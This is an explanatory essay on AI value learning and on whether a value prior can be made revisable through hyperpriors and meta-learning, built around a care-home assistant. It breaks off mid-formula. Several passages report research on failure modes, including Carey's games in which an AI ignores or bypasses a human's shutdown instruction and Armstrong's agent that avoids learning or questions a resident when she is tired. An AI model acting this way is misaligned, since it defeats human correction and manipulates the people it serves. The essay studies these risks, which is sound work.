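# Hyperpriors and meta-learning as ways to make an AI's value prior revisable

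## What a value prior is and why one would want to revise it

A value learner is an AI system that is uncertain what it should value and learns from evidence such as people's choices, requests and complaints. Its value prior is the set of probabilities it gives to candidate sets of values before it sees any evidence. Designers choose both the prior and the rule by which evidence changes it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, have therefore asked whether a system could also learn the prior and the rule, so that a designer's early mistake could be corrected.

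Value learning began as an answer to the difficulty of writing values down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a very capable machine with the goal of curing cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Soares doubts that prohibiting specific actions would help, because a machine still maximising the wrong quantity will switch to the closest alternative that nobody has forbidden.

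Daniel Dewey had proposed an alternative in 2011, which was to give the agent "a pool of possible utility functions and a probability distribution" over them (quoted in *Value learning*, an entry on the forum LessWrong). A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned a similar idea into a two-player game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows the reward function, which scores what happens in the game. Both players receive the human's reward, and both start from the same known distribution over what that reward might be.

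### An assistant in a care home

Suppose a care home installs an AI assistant to help one resident through the day. It offers her an arm on the stairs and controls the lock on the garden door. Her safety and her independence will eventually conflict, and the assistant has to learn which she puts first. Its designers have given it three fixed parts.

One is the value prior, which the designers set at 80% on "safety first" and 20% on "independence first" because they have read that most people in such homes are afraid of falling.

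The human model is the learner's assumption about how people's values produce their behaviour and feedback. For example, the model might give a resident who puts safety first a one-in-ten chance of refusing an offered arm, and a resident who puts independence first a six-in-ten chance.

The remaining part is the update rule, the procedure that turns old beliefs and new evidence into new beliefs. The standard choice is Bayes' rule. In words: the probability of a set of values after the evidence is proportional to its probability before, multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if those were the person's values. In symbols, with v for a candidate set of values and e for the evidence:

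P(v | e) = P(e | v) × P(v) / Σ P(e | v′) × P(v′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates v′ and makes the new probabilities add up to one. P(v) is the value prior and P(e | v) is the human model.

Now the resident refuses the arm. For "independence first" the product is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and for "safety first" it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The new probability that she puts independence first is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. A second refusal raises it to 90%.

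*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the usual formula for turning these probabilities into a choice of action. The assistant scores each action under every candidate utility function, weights each score by the probability that the candidate is correct, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a solitary walk in the garden is worth +10 if she puts independence first and −8 if she puts safety first, and keeping the door locked is worth 0 in both cases. At the original 20% probability that she puts independence first, the walk scores −4.4, so the assistant keeps the door locked. After one refusal the walk scores +2.8, which is enough for the assistant to open it.

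A fault in any of the three parts is enough to spoil this. If the residents who wave the arm away are frightened and don't trust a machine beside them on the stairs, two refusals leave the assistant 90% confident of the wrong answer, even though the prior was reasonable and the arithmetic correct. If the designers instead chose a more cautious update rule that counts each observation at half strength, by taking the square root of the likelihood ratio, the first refusal raises "independence first" only to 38%, and the door stays locked on the same evidence.

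The prior can also give the truth zero probability, which is a worse failure than being lopsided. Suppose this woman cares most about not being a burden to her daughter, and that possibility lies outside the prior's support, the set of hypotheses to which it gives more than zero probability. Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability, so one that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever she does over the next ten years.

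How hard a prior is to revise depends on the model of human behavior used with it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studied a robot and a person who build one of two shapes out of blocks, when only the person knows which shape to build. The robot models the person as working alone, without trying to inform the robot. At the decisive moment, placing a block at the side is the only best move for the shape the person wants, but it is also one of two equally good moves for the other shape. Seeing that move can therefore at most double the robot's odds on the right shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, doubling the odds is not enough, and nothing the person does will stop the robot from building it.

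Lazarski and Fernández Fisac then changed the human model so that the robot assumes the person chooses moves partly to send a message. The robot can then settle the question from the person's move, whatever it believed at the start. The prior was hopeless only when combined with the earlier human model. But the researchers had to change that model themselves, since the robot had no means of doing so.

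### Why a fixed prior worries people

In an actual care home, a nurse would complain about this sort of trouble and the supplier would change a number in the prior. The assistant can't revise the prior through its own learning, but the people around it can revise it whenever they like. A fixed prior is more worrying in highly autonomous AI, meaning systems that act for long stretches without anyone checking, or that people can no longer easily retrain or switch off. A mistake in such a system's prior may never be noticed, and anyone who does notice it may be unable to correct it.

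It can be hard to notice that a value prior is wrong. Soares describes trainers who teach a system what is valuable by showing it happy people, rated highly, and suffering people, rated poorly. The trainers don't think to include mechanical dolls that imitate happiness, and the simplest generalisation from the examples may rate such dolls very highly. Soares writes that mistakes of this kind could be "both dangerous and difficult to notice". In the care home, an assistant that wrongly settles on "safety first" would also be hard to catch, because the days are calm, nobody falls, and staff don't file incident reports about a locked garden door.

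The learner would struggle to catch the error itself, because it has little to check the prior against except the prior. In an exchange about *In defense of open minded UDT*, an essay on decision theory, one side argues that an agent "has no choice but to trust its own prior", since the prior is the most accurate description of reality the agent can articulate. The other side replies that this treats priors as merely subjective, when what a prior ought to contain may be an open philosophical question. That seems a fair objection to the general claim, but it is less reassuring about a machine that runs Bayes' rule on a fixed prior, because such a machine does not consider that question.

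Outside correction can fail too. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a series of small games in which a human advises an AI system and may tell it to shut down. In 90% of cases the system has the right formula for the human's reward. In the other 10% a programmer's error has reversed a sign, and the system assigns zero probability to such an error. The error does harm in half of those cases, 5% of the total, when the system ignores the shutdown instruction and the human loses 50 points. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5 points. The most the human can gain in any round is 2 points, so no strategy gives the human an average gain.

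Hard-coding the system to obey the shutdown instruction fixed the problem in the game, until Carey gave the system a way to bypass the point where the human could issue it. Carey adds that a wrong prior would produce the same failures with trivial changes to the set-up. Carey chose the numbers to make a point, and they don't measure how often real systems would behave this way. They do show that uncertainty about values leads a system to defer only when the uncertainty covers the thing that is actually wrong.

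A value learner may also decline to look for evidence. Values differ from ordinary facts here because, as Armstrong points out, an agent learning new values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn. Armstrong's example is an agent split evenly between "baking cakes is right" and "killing is right". It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmers which is right. If it scores its future conduct by its present, divided values, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

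Armstrong traces that version to a mistake in how people often write the formula. A subtler version remains after the mistake is corrected. An agent that can predict the answer, and would find the resulting values harder to satisfy, still gains by staying ignorant. Preventing this also requires that no action change the agent's expected probability for any candidate set of values, whatever fact the agent takes as given. That condition keeps the agent from steering its own learning, but it doesn't make the starting probabilities right.

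### Moving the choice up a level

If designers can't be trusted to pick the prior, the obvious alternative is to have the system learn it too. In his 2020 essay *Learning Normativity*, alignment researcher Abram Demski described where this leads as a series of increasingly sophisticated approaches.

At the lowest level, people specify the values directly. Demski rejects this because nobody knows what to write, and anything people can write is likely to go wrong once a system optimises it hard. An assistant told to "prevent falls" might do best by keeping the resident in bed.

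At the next level up, the system learns the values, as the assistant described so far does. This is an improvement because the resident's own behaviour now influences what the assistant learns. But someone must now specify how it learns. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same point about the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where designers must specify a prior over reward functions instead of a reward function. A poor specification at this level can also allow the system to manipulate the resident. For example, an assistant that learns from her answers to its questions could ask them when she is tired, a trick that Armstrong mentions.

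At the next level, the system learns how to learn. Our assistant might study how experienced carers read their residents and take its prior and its human model from them. This also helps, because carers may know that a refusal on the stairs often means fear. But it still leaves open which carers the assistant should study and what counts as having captured their judgement. Demski notes that people don't fully endorse their own reactions. Copying the carers exactly would therefore be a mistake, and any departure from them needs a standard of its own.

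The ladder has no obvious top. With each step, Demski writes, "we seem to gain something, but we're also stuck with a new specification problem" one level higher. Demski proposes building one system that learns at every level at once. The important question is whether the specification problem is any smaller at the top than at the bottom, and the ladder alone doesn't settle it. Demski observes an apparent gain over a few steps but doesn't measure it.

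### Three senses of "revisable"

Much of the disagreement about these schemes comes from the word "revisable", which people use for at least three different things.

(a) Beliefs about values change with evidence. Every value learner is revisable in this sense, including the assistant that moved from 20% to 60% when the resident refused its arm. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal", not the goal itself. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with a joke in which people finally build an AI that optimises their preferences instead of its own, and it sets out to tile the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, while remaining suitably uncertain about what that colour is.

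(b) The prior brought to the next case changes. Suppose the assistant has served forty residents, and thirty of them turned out to put independence first. It would be unreasonable to still assume the designers' original 20% for the forty-first. A system revisable in this sense starts with a probability much closer to 75%, before she has done anything.

(c) The whole mapping from evidence to values changes, in ways the designers did not provide for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as a conditional distribution that assigns a probability to each reward function, given any complete history of actions and observations. In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. The answer changes the child's beliefs, but the mapping from each possible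 answer to a conclusion was already fixed before the child asked. Sense (c) requires that mapping to change. For example, the child might come to think that a parent's word doesn't settle a career.

In the care home, sense (c) would mean something like no longer asking whether the resident puts safety or independence first. Perhaps she has no fixed ranking. She wants independence on good days and safety after a bad night, and she would call it silly to ask which comes first. An assistant with only two candidate rankings on its list can only describe her as a mixture of them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this objection to assistance games, another name for the human-and-robot games described earlier, because the robot is uncertain which utility function the human has but takes for granted that a utility function is the right way to represent her.

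Nobody disputes that machines can have (a), and (b) is routine in statistics, but people disagree about whether (b) gives any of (c). A sceptic will say that the designers also wrote the rule by which forty residents alter the prior for the forty-first, so their design already determined the new starting point. This can be proved for priors stacked on priors, because the whole stack is equivalent to a single fixed prior. An optimist will answer that the designers neither knew nor chose what the learned prior would be, and that they may be able to write a decent rule for learning priors even where they would have written a bad prior. Most of the argument is about two techniques for getting (b).

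A hyperprior is a probability distribution over hyperparameters, the quantities that determine which prior a learner uses. It is therefore a distribution over priors. In the care home example, the designers' original prior fixed the share of residents who put independence first at 20%. A hyperprior might instead spread probability over every possible share.

Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. A meta-learned assistant would train on the records of many past residents, and this training would shape both its initial guess about a new resident and how it learns about them after that.

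## How a stack of priors reduces to a single prior

Suppose the designers of the care home assistant can't agree on its prior. One has read that residents of such homes are mostly afraid of falling, and wants to start at 90% on "safety first". Another has worked in a home where nearly everyone resented help, and wants 20%. They compromise on a hyperprior that puts half its weight on each candidate, and leave the evidence to show who was right. That looks like progress, since neither designer has imposed a number. But before the assistant has seen anything, its probability that a resident puts safety first is

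0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

and everything it goes on to conclude about that resident is what it would have concluded if the designers had simply typed in 0.55. This average over the candidates is the marginal prior.

### One resident, any number of levels

We call the 90% candidate the cautious prior and the 20% candidate the relaxed prior. The resident then asks a carer for the code to the garden door. If someone who puts independence first has a 0.6 chance of asking, and someone who puts safety first has a 0.2 chance, the request is three times as likely under "independence first".

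The shorter way to update ignores the hyperprior and starts from the 0.55 probability of "safety first". Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 for "safety first" and 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 for "independence first". The probability of "safety first" therefore drops to 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.27), or about 0.29.

The long way is to update each candidate prior separately, and also update the weight on each one according to how well it predicted the request.

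| | Cautious prior | Relaxed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the request | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Safety first" before the request | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Probability given to the request | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Weight after the request | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| "Safety first" after the request | 0.75 | 0.08 |

Averaging the last row with the new weights gives 0.29 again. The assistant's odds on the relaxed prior have gone from even to better than two to one. It has learned something about which designer was right, but this has made no difference to what it believes about her.

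The numbers aren't a coincidence. Write θ for the resident's values, φ for the hyperparameter that picks the prior, and e for the evidence. The long way computes

p(θ | e) = Σ [p(e | θ) p(θ | φ) / p(e | φ)] × [p(e | φ) p(φ) / p(e)]

where the sum runs over φ. The first bracket is the updated belief under one candidate prior, and the second is that candidate's updated weight. The term p(e | φ), which measures how well the candidate predicted the evidence, appears once below the line and once above it, so it cancels. What remains is

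p(θ | e) = p(e | θ) × Σ p(θ | φ) p(φ) / p(e) = p(e | θ) p(θ) / p(e)

which is Bayes' rule applied to the marginal prior.

More levels change nothing. With n hyperparameters stacked on one another, the marginal prior is

p(θ) = ∫…∫ p(θ | φ₁) p(φ₁ | φ₂) … p(φₙ) dφ₁…dφₙ

Averaging over the top hyperparameter, φₙ, leaves an ordinary distribution over the hyperparameter below it, so a stack of n levels becomes a stack of n − 1. Repeating this step eventually leaves only p(θ). For example, the designers might also disagree about the 50/50 split, with one wanting 80/20 in favour of the cautious prior and the other wanting 20/80. If they choose between the two by tossing a coin, the weights still average to 50/50 and the marginal prior is still 0.55.

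The derivation assumes that φ affects the evidence only through the resident's values. But a hyperparameter might also govern the human model, for instance by setting how often frightened people refuse help. θ must then include both a set of values and a human model, and the stack reduces to one prior over such pairs.

A stack of priors also leads to the same decisions as the single prior it reduces to. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, shows this for any agent that maximises expected utility. Calculating expected utility only involves multiplying and adding, so the agent can average over the candidate priors first or last and get the same result. In the example of the solitary walk in the garden, the payoffs are +10 and −8. After her request, the walk scores −3.5 under the cautious prior and +8.6 under the relaxed one. The weighted average is +4.8, which is also the score that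 the single probability of 0.29 gives directly, so the assistant opens the door.

The two levels can be reduced to one even if they contain different kinds of probability. The share of residents who put safety first is a fact about the home, while the hyperprior is somebody's opinion about that fact. Kyburg considers a similar case, a die loaded in an unknown way. Each possible loading is a set of long-run frequencies, and the gambler has degrees of belief about the loadings. A bet on the tenth roll depends only on the result of that roll, so for the bet the frequencies and beliefs combine into one number. Kyburg grants that working in stages may be easier to compute and that the marginal distributions alone can lose information. The lost information doesn't matter for a single resident, but it becomes important once there is a second.

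### Woodbury's objection and the endless hierarchy

The result came up in an attempt to repair a theory of probability as personal opinion. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1954) was bothered that people feel sure of some of their probabilities and unsure of others. For example, someone might think that all thirty-two outcomes of five coin tosses are equally likely, and also that four or five heads is likelier than heads on the first two tosses. The first opinion makes those probabilities 6/32 and 8/32, so the two opinions conflict. Most people would keep the first and drop the second because they are surer of the first, but nothing in Savage's theory requires this.

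If the probability of an event is itself uncertain, the spread of possible probabilities reduces to a single probability, its average. Savage reports this as an objection, raised by the statistician Max Woodbury, to using probabilities of probabilities to express how sure someone is. Savage calls the average the composite probability, which would then play "the allegedly villainous role that secondary probability was intended to obviate". Someone who distrusts the bare figure of 0.55 and replaces it with a spread of possible figures still acts on the average of the spread, which is another single figure.

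Savage adds that a second order seems to invite a third, and so on without end. He thinks even an endless hierarchy would not escape Woodbury's objection, because the composite probability would be the limit of a sequence: the average, the average of the averages, and so on. He holds that this limit must exist in any interpretable theory of this sort, though others dispute how much this settles. If he is right, an endless stack has no top-level distribution but still reduces to a single prior, given by the limit. Designers also can't write down infinitely many levels one at a time, so they would have to give a rule that generates the levels, and that rule would fix the limit.

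Savage considered it a real shortcoming that his theory didn't address the feeling of being unsure, but he thought second-order probabilities were the wrong way to fix it.

### Hypotheses that start at zero

The resident in the first section cares most about not being a burden to her daughter, a value to which the assistant's prior gave zero probability. A hyperprior helps her only if someone has given that value some probability in at least one of the candidate priors. The marginal prior is a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities, which are never negative, so it is zero exactly when every candidate with positive weight gives zero. The cautious and relaxed priors divide all their probability between safety and independence, so mixing them in any proportion, under any number of further levels, leaves "not a burden" at zero.

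Savage similarly notes that if a person is virtually certain at the outset that a coin's unknown bias lies outside some range, "no amount of evidence can alter that opinion".

A very small weight is enough to change this. Suppose the designers add a third candidate prior with 1% of the weight, and it gives "not a burden" a 30% chance. The marginal probability of "not a burden" is then 0.003. If she does three things that are each ten times as likely under "not a burden" as under either alternative, that probability rises to 75%. With a hyperprior, a hypothesis can therefore become probable even if most of the candidate priors omit it. This is useful in practice because a team can pool its members' guesses instead of choosing one, though the pool will only include a hypothesis if at least one member thought of it.

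### Several residents at once

Statisticians use hierarchical priors all the time and benefit from them, so the hierarchy must do more than express 0.55 in an elaborate way, which is all it seems to have done so far.

Savage points out that a person may be sure that the probability of heads on a penny's first toss is one half and yet not think the penny is fair, because he is convinced that it is a trick penny that always falls the same way but doesn't know which way. He agrees about the first toss with somebody who thinks the penny is fair, but once they have both seen the result, they disagree completely about the second.

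The same thing happens in the care home when a second resident arrives, if the same candidate prior applies to both. Averaging over the two candidates gives these probabilities for the pair:

| | Second resident: safety first | Second resident: independence first |
|---|---|---|
| First resident: safety first | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| First resident: independence first | 0.125 | 0.325 |

Each resident individually still has a 0.55 chance of putting safety first. Under the hierarchy, the residents are correlated, so learning that the first puts safety first raises the probability for the second from 0.55 to 0.77, and learning the opposite lowers it to 0.28. If they were independent, the top left cell would be 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, and learning about the first resident would leave the probability for the second at 0.55.

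So the hierarchy makes a difference, and it reduces to a single prior only over all the residents together. The four numbers in the table are such a prior, and they contain no hyperparameter. If designers entered those four numbers and deleted the hyperprior, the assistant would draw the same conclusions about both residents from any evidence about either.

A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows how general this is. Cases are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their joint probability. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, describes this as a judgement that the labels on the cases are uninformative. De Finetti proved that if a sequence of yes-or-no cases is exchangeable however far it continues, its joint probabilities are exactly those of a hierarchy with an unknown rate, a distribution over that rate, and cases that are independent given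 the rate. Conversely, any such hierarchy makes the cases exchangeable, so the hierarchy and the exchangeable prior describe the same joint distribution over the cases.

For example, suppose the hyperprior spreads probability evenly over every possible share of residents who put independence first. For forty residents this is the same as saying that each total from zero to forty is equally probable, and so is each ordering of a given total. Nothing in that second description sounds like learning a prior. Yet if thirty of the forty put independence first, both descriptions give the forty-first resident a probability of 31/42, or about 74%. (Whether pooling people in this way makes a learner more accurate is a separate matter.)

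Savage points out that, by the theorem, a learner can treat past cases as irrelevant to future ones only if its distribution over the rate puts all its weight on a single value. The designers' original prior, which put 20% on "independence first" for every resident regardless of the others, was a hyperprior of this kind. It allowed for uncertainty about each resident but fixed the rate across the population at 20%, so no amount of evidence could change that rate.

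Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, gives a numerical example of the same problem. Giving each of a hundred unknown positive quantities its own uniform prior from 0 to 100 implies that their average is almost certainly close to 50, with a standard deviation of only 2.9, even though the prior seems to assume very little. A hierarchical prior avoids this by letting the quantities share an unknown mean. For a large family of hierarchies, Brewer finds that using such a prior amounts to assuming a specified distribution for a summary of the whole collection, such as its average. On this account, the hyperparameter is a device for making the calculation manageable, and the real content of the prior is a claim about the population.

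This gives designers something definite to argue about, because they may be able to say how surprised they would be if 95% of residents wanted the same thing, even if they have no idea what one resident wants.

They also have to decide who belongs to the population. In Bernardo's example of a drug trial with different doses, both sexes and several ethnic groups, one would hesitate to treat all the patients as exchangeable, but might well treat those of the same sex and ethnic group on the same dose that way. In the care home, the residents of a dementia ward may not belong in the same population as the rest. An assistant whose prior makes all residents exchangeable uses only the totals, so it cannot learn that the order matters. If the first twenty residents prioritize safety, then a safer staircase is installed and the next twenty prioritize independence, the assistant will expect an even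 split from then on.

The choice of candidates has a similar effect. Suppose residents really are split evenly, but the hyperprior contains only the cautious prior and the relaxed one. After forty residents, twenty of each kind, the odds in favour of the relaxed prior are about 100,000 to one. The assistant will still give each newcomer an 80% chance of putting independence first. It will be very confident in that figure because its candidates don't include one half, and more data will make it more confident in the same wrong figure.

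### A hyperprior that excludes nothing

An optimist will say that two candidate priors are too few, and that the designers in these examples should have included thousands, or every prior that anybody could describe, and used the evidence to choose among them.

The mathematics is kind to this idea. The usual way to score a predictor is its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so that confident mistakes cost a lot. Let a mixture ξ average over many candidate predictors, and let w be the weight on the true one, μ. For any sequence of observations x, the mixture's probability is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of these is w × μ(x). Therefore

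ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) − ln w

The mixture's loss exceeds the loss of the true candidate by at most −ln w, where w is the true candidate's prior weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) both derive this bound. It holds on every sequence and limits the total excess loss over all time. If the true candidate has a weight of one in a thousand, the excess is at most 6.9 nats (units of log loss under natural logarithms). This equals the loss from assigning a probability of one in a thousand to a single event that then happens, and it is negligible when spread over ten thousand observations. A weight of one in a million only doubles the bound.

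If the top level gives a family of priors a weight of 1/10, and that family gives the true hypothesis 1/100, then w is 1/1000 and the two levels add 2.3 and 4.6 nats to the bound. The bound depends only on the product, so a flat list that gave the hypothesis the same weight would give the same bound.

This is a strong argument for breadth, and I would not expect a sceptic to object much where prediction is concerned. But it requires w to be greater than zero, and the bound covers only predictions of what the learner observes. Two sets of values that lead to the same behaviour predict it equally well, so a low log loss doesn't show which set is right.

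The most ambitious attempt to give every hypothesis a weight w above zero is the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It includes every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can run it exactly, for a reason that Sterkenburg sets out and that generalises an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can run that predictor at each step and output whichever binary digit it rates no likelier than the other. The predictor never assigns the correct digit more than a 50% chance, so it loses at least 0.69 nats on every digit forever, while the program that generates the sequence would lose nothing. If the predictor had given that program any weight w above zero, its extra loss would have stopped growing at −ln w. So every prior that an actual machine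 can use leaves out some computable pattern.

Even if the ideal version were available, the designers would still have to choose a reference machine, the programming language in which to measure a program's length. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much this choice can matter. On an ordinary reference machine, the exact string of results from a million coin tosses has a probability of about one in 2 to the power of a million. A second machine could print that string whenever its input starts with 0, and otherwise drop the first digit and behave like the ordinary machine. It can still run every program, so it is just as universal, but it gives the string a probability above one half.

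For prediction, switching machines changes the total loss by at most a constant, because each machine can imitate the other using a fixed prefix. The bound above gives the size of that constant. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, accepts that different universal priors converge as data accumulates, but finds two problems with relying on this. First, after a long run of zeros, one universal prior may expect another zero while a second expects a one, and the theory gives no basis for calling either machine more natural. Second, the computable approximations, the only versions anyone could build, don't always converge. A care home assistant gets only a few hundred observations of a resident, so convergence in the long run does little to help her.

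Even a universal prior can fail when an agent has to act. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a universal prior over environments. For any computable way of behaving, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on one environment. That environment is normal as long as the agent keeps to the chosen behaviour, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The prior spreads its remaining weight over all the other environments, so it excludes none of them.

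While the agent conforms, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so the agent's probability for the threat never falls. If that probability is 99% and rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating can be worth at most 0.01, and the agent conforms as long as it expects more than that from conforming. Its predictions about what it sees may be excellent throughout. An assistant in the care home that believes, for no good reason, that unlocking the garden door leads to permanent disaster will never unlock it, and so will never find out whether the belief is true.

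Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the point and gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. But designers have to add exploration to the way the agent chooses actions. The exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss must also sometimes take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which would be unacceptable with a frail resident on the stairs.

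Perhaps the machine could be learned too, by putting a hyperprior over machines. Müller tried a version of this, weighting each machine by how easily the others imitate it, on the theory that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The weights would have to be a fixed point, meaning that using them to average the probabilities with which machines imitate one another would return the same weights. The hierarchy would then have determined its own top level. But Müller proved that no such weights exist for the set of all machines. One can construct an endless chain of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that climbs towards one, so the weight keeps moving along the chain without settling. Some restricted sets of machines do have a fixed point, but then somebody must choose the set. A simpler proposal is to accept only machines that a trusted reference machine can imitate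 with a short program, but Leike and Hutter object that this "just pushes the choice" to the reference machine.

### Many priors and no weights

The reduction takes a weighted average of the priors, so a learner could avoid it by keeping several priors without weighting them. In a note to the later edition of his book, Savage calls this a tempting way to represent being unsure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee whose members each have their own probabilities.

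If the assistant has both the cautious prior and the relaxed prior, with no hyperprior over them, its probability for "safety first" is a range from 0.20 to 0.90. After the resident asks for the door code, updating each prior by Bayes' rule changes the range to 0.08 to 0.75. The proof above doesn't apply here because a single prior gives one probability, so it can't represent this range. A set of priors can therefore express something that a hyperprior can't.

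The membership of the set stays fixed, so if every member gives "not a burden" zero probability, it remains at zero. The designers also need a new rule for choosing actions when the members disagree. After the request, the garden walk scores −3.5 under one member and +8.6 under the other. An assistant that goes by the worst case keeps the door locked, while one that acts whenever any member gives a positive score opens it. A second piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise the lower score to +1, and both rules would then open the door. Until then, the outcome depends on the rule, which the evidence doesn't change.

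An assistant whose set contains every possible prior never learns anything, so making the set that large doesn't avoid the problem of choosing its members. However many times the resident asks for the code, some prior in the set gives "safety first" such a high initial probability that the requests barely change it, and another gives the opposite an equally high one. The range of probabilities for "safety first" therefore stays at 0 to 1.

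The statistician Peter Walley, who proved this in general, suggested a milder version called near-ignorance, in which the set of priors places no constraint on the next case but some constraint on the population. This works when the learner sees each case directly. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that it can fail when the learner sees only imperfect signals. The paper's example is a medical test that sometimes gives false positives and sometimes false negatives. However many patients are tested, and whatever the results, the probability that the next patient is healthy still ranges from 0 to 1, even if the chance of error is tiny. This happens because the set includes priors that make it almost certain that nearly everyone is healthy, or that nearly everyone is ill, and under those priors any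 run of results can be explained as errors.

Like the doctor with the test, a value learner has only indirect evidence. It sees people's refusals and requests but not the values behind them, and people with either priority will sometimes refuse and sometimes make requests. An assistant that starts with a near-ignorant prior could therefore observe a thousand residents and still be unable to predict anything about the next one.

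Philosophers call the general problem belief inertia, and they disagree about how damaging it is. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, explains that sets of priors are attractive because evidence is often too thin to justify an exact probability. But *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* reports that Vallinder and Roger White both object that agents with such sets get stuck in ambivalence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia is no problem for a large class of sets. That seems right, since the two-member set above learned well. But Piatti and colleagues would add that the extreme members must be removed, and that removing them means giving up near-ignorance. The designers must then decide which priors are too extreme to include, and they must do so before the assistant meets anyone.

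## Learning a prior from many people or many tasks

A hyperprior becomes useful when there is more than one case to learn from. In the care home, learning that the first resident puts safety first raises the assistant's probability that the second does too from 0.55 to 0.77. If the assistant treated residents as independent, that probability would stay at 0.55.

That can decide whether the second resident gets her walk. With the same payoffs as before, +10 or −8, a solitary walk has an expected score of +0.1 if the probability that she puts safety first is 0.55. An assistant that treats residents as statistically independent therefore opens the door, by a narrow margin, whatever it knows about the first resident. An assistant that pools its evidence scores the walk at −3.9 if the first resident put safety first, and locks the door. If the first resident put independence first, it scores the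 walk at +5.0 and opens the door. By its own probabilities, this policy is worth 2.25 points on average, compared with 0.1 for ignoring the first resident.

A real assistant would see only the first resident's behaviour. When she asked for the door code, the assistant's probability that she puts safety first fell from 0.55 to 0.29. The same request lowered the probability for the second resident, who has done nothing yet, but only to 0.42. It had less effect because it is evidence about the second resident only through what it suggests about the home.

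### How the cost of not knowing the prior falls

Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, describes a 1990s model that shows how large this gain can become. In the model, tasks come from an objective distribution that the learner doesn't know. In the care home, a task is learning about one resident, and the distribution is the mix of people the home admits. The learner has a family of candidate priors, one of which matches that distribution, and a subjective hyperprior over the family. It updates the hyperprior by Bayes' rule as tasks arrive and uses the result as its prior for the next task.

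The hyperprior now represents beliefs about something the learner can sample, so the learner can find out from experience that one candidate prior is better than another. Baxter uses handwriting to illustrate what tasks might share. Straightening and centring an image helps with recognising every letter, so a learner that discovers this step while learning some letters needs less data for the rest.

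Suppose that describing a task takes *a* numbers of its own and *b* numbers that all the tasks have in common. After *m* examples of each of *n* tasks, the learner's total excess log loss per task is roughly

(ln m / 2) × (a + b/n)

For a learner that knew the right prior from the start, the figure would be (ln m / 2) × a. Not knowing the prior adds the b/n part, which is b divided among the n tasks. If it takes 3 numbers to describe a resident and 60 to describe what residents have in common, such as how fear shows in their behaviour, then a + b/n is 63 with one resident, 9 with ten and 4 with sixty. It never drops below 3, because the numbers particular to one resident can't be learned from other residents' records.

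Baxter gets a similar result for neural networks that learn features, which are useful summaries of the raw input. The number of examples each task needs to reach a given accuracy is at most proportional to k + W/n, where n is the number of tasks, k is the number of features, and W is the number of adjustable weights that compute them. Once the network has learned the features, a new task needs only about k examples. If the tasks share no features, W is zero and the bound per task is the same for a hundred tasks as for one.

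Baxter gives the best reason to think that designers could write a decent rule for learning priors even where they would have written a bad prior, as the optimist from the first section hoped. Designers must still choose the candidates the learner searches, which Baxter calls the hyper-bias, and a bad choice leaves the learner with nothing good to find. But this choice can assume much less than a prior does, because it is easier to say that some small set of useful features exists than to say what the features are.

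### A guarantee that separates tasks from data

Baxter's Bayesian result assumes that one of the candidate priors is right. Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, prove a guarantee that doesn't need this. PAC-Bayes theory limits how far a learner's error on new data is likely to exceed its error on the data it trained on. Here the new data come from a new task, and errors run from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

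error on a new task ≤ average training error + A + B

A = (1/n) Σᵢ √{ [D(H‖H₀) + E D(Qᵢ‖P) + ln(2nmᵢ/δ)] / [2(mᵢ − 1)] }

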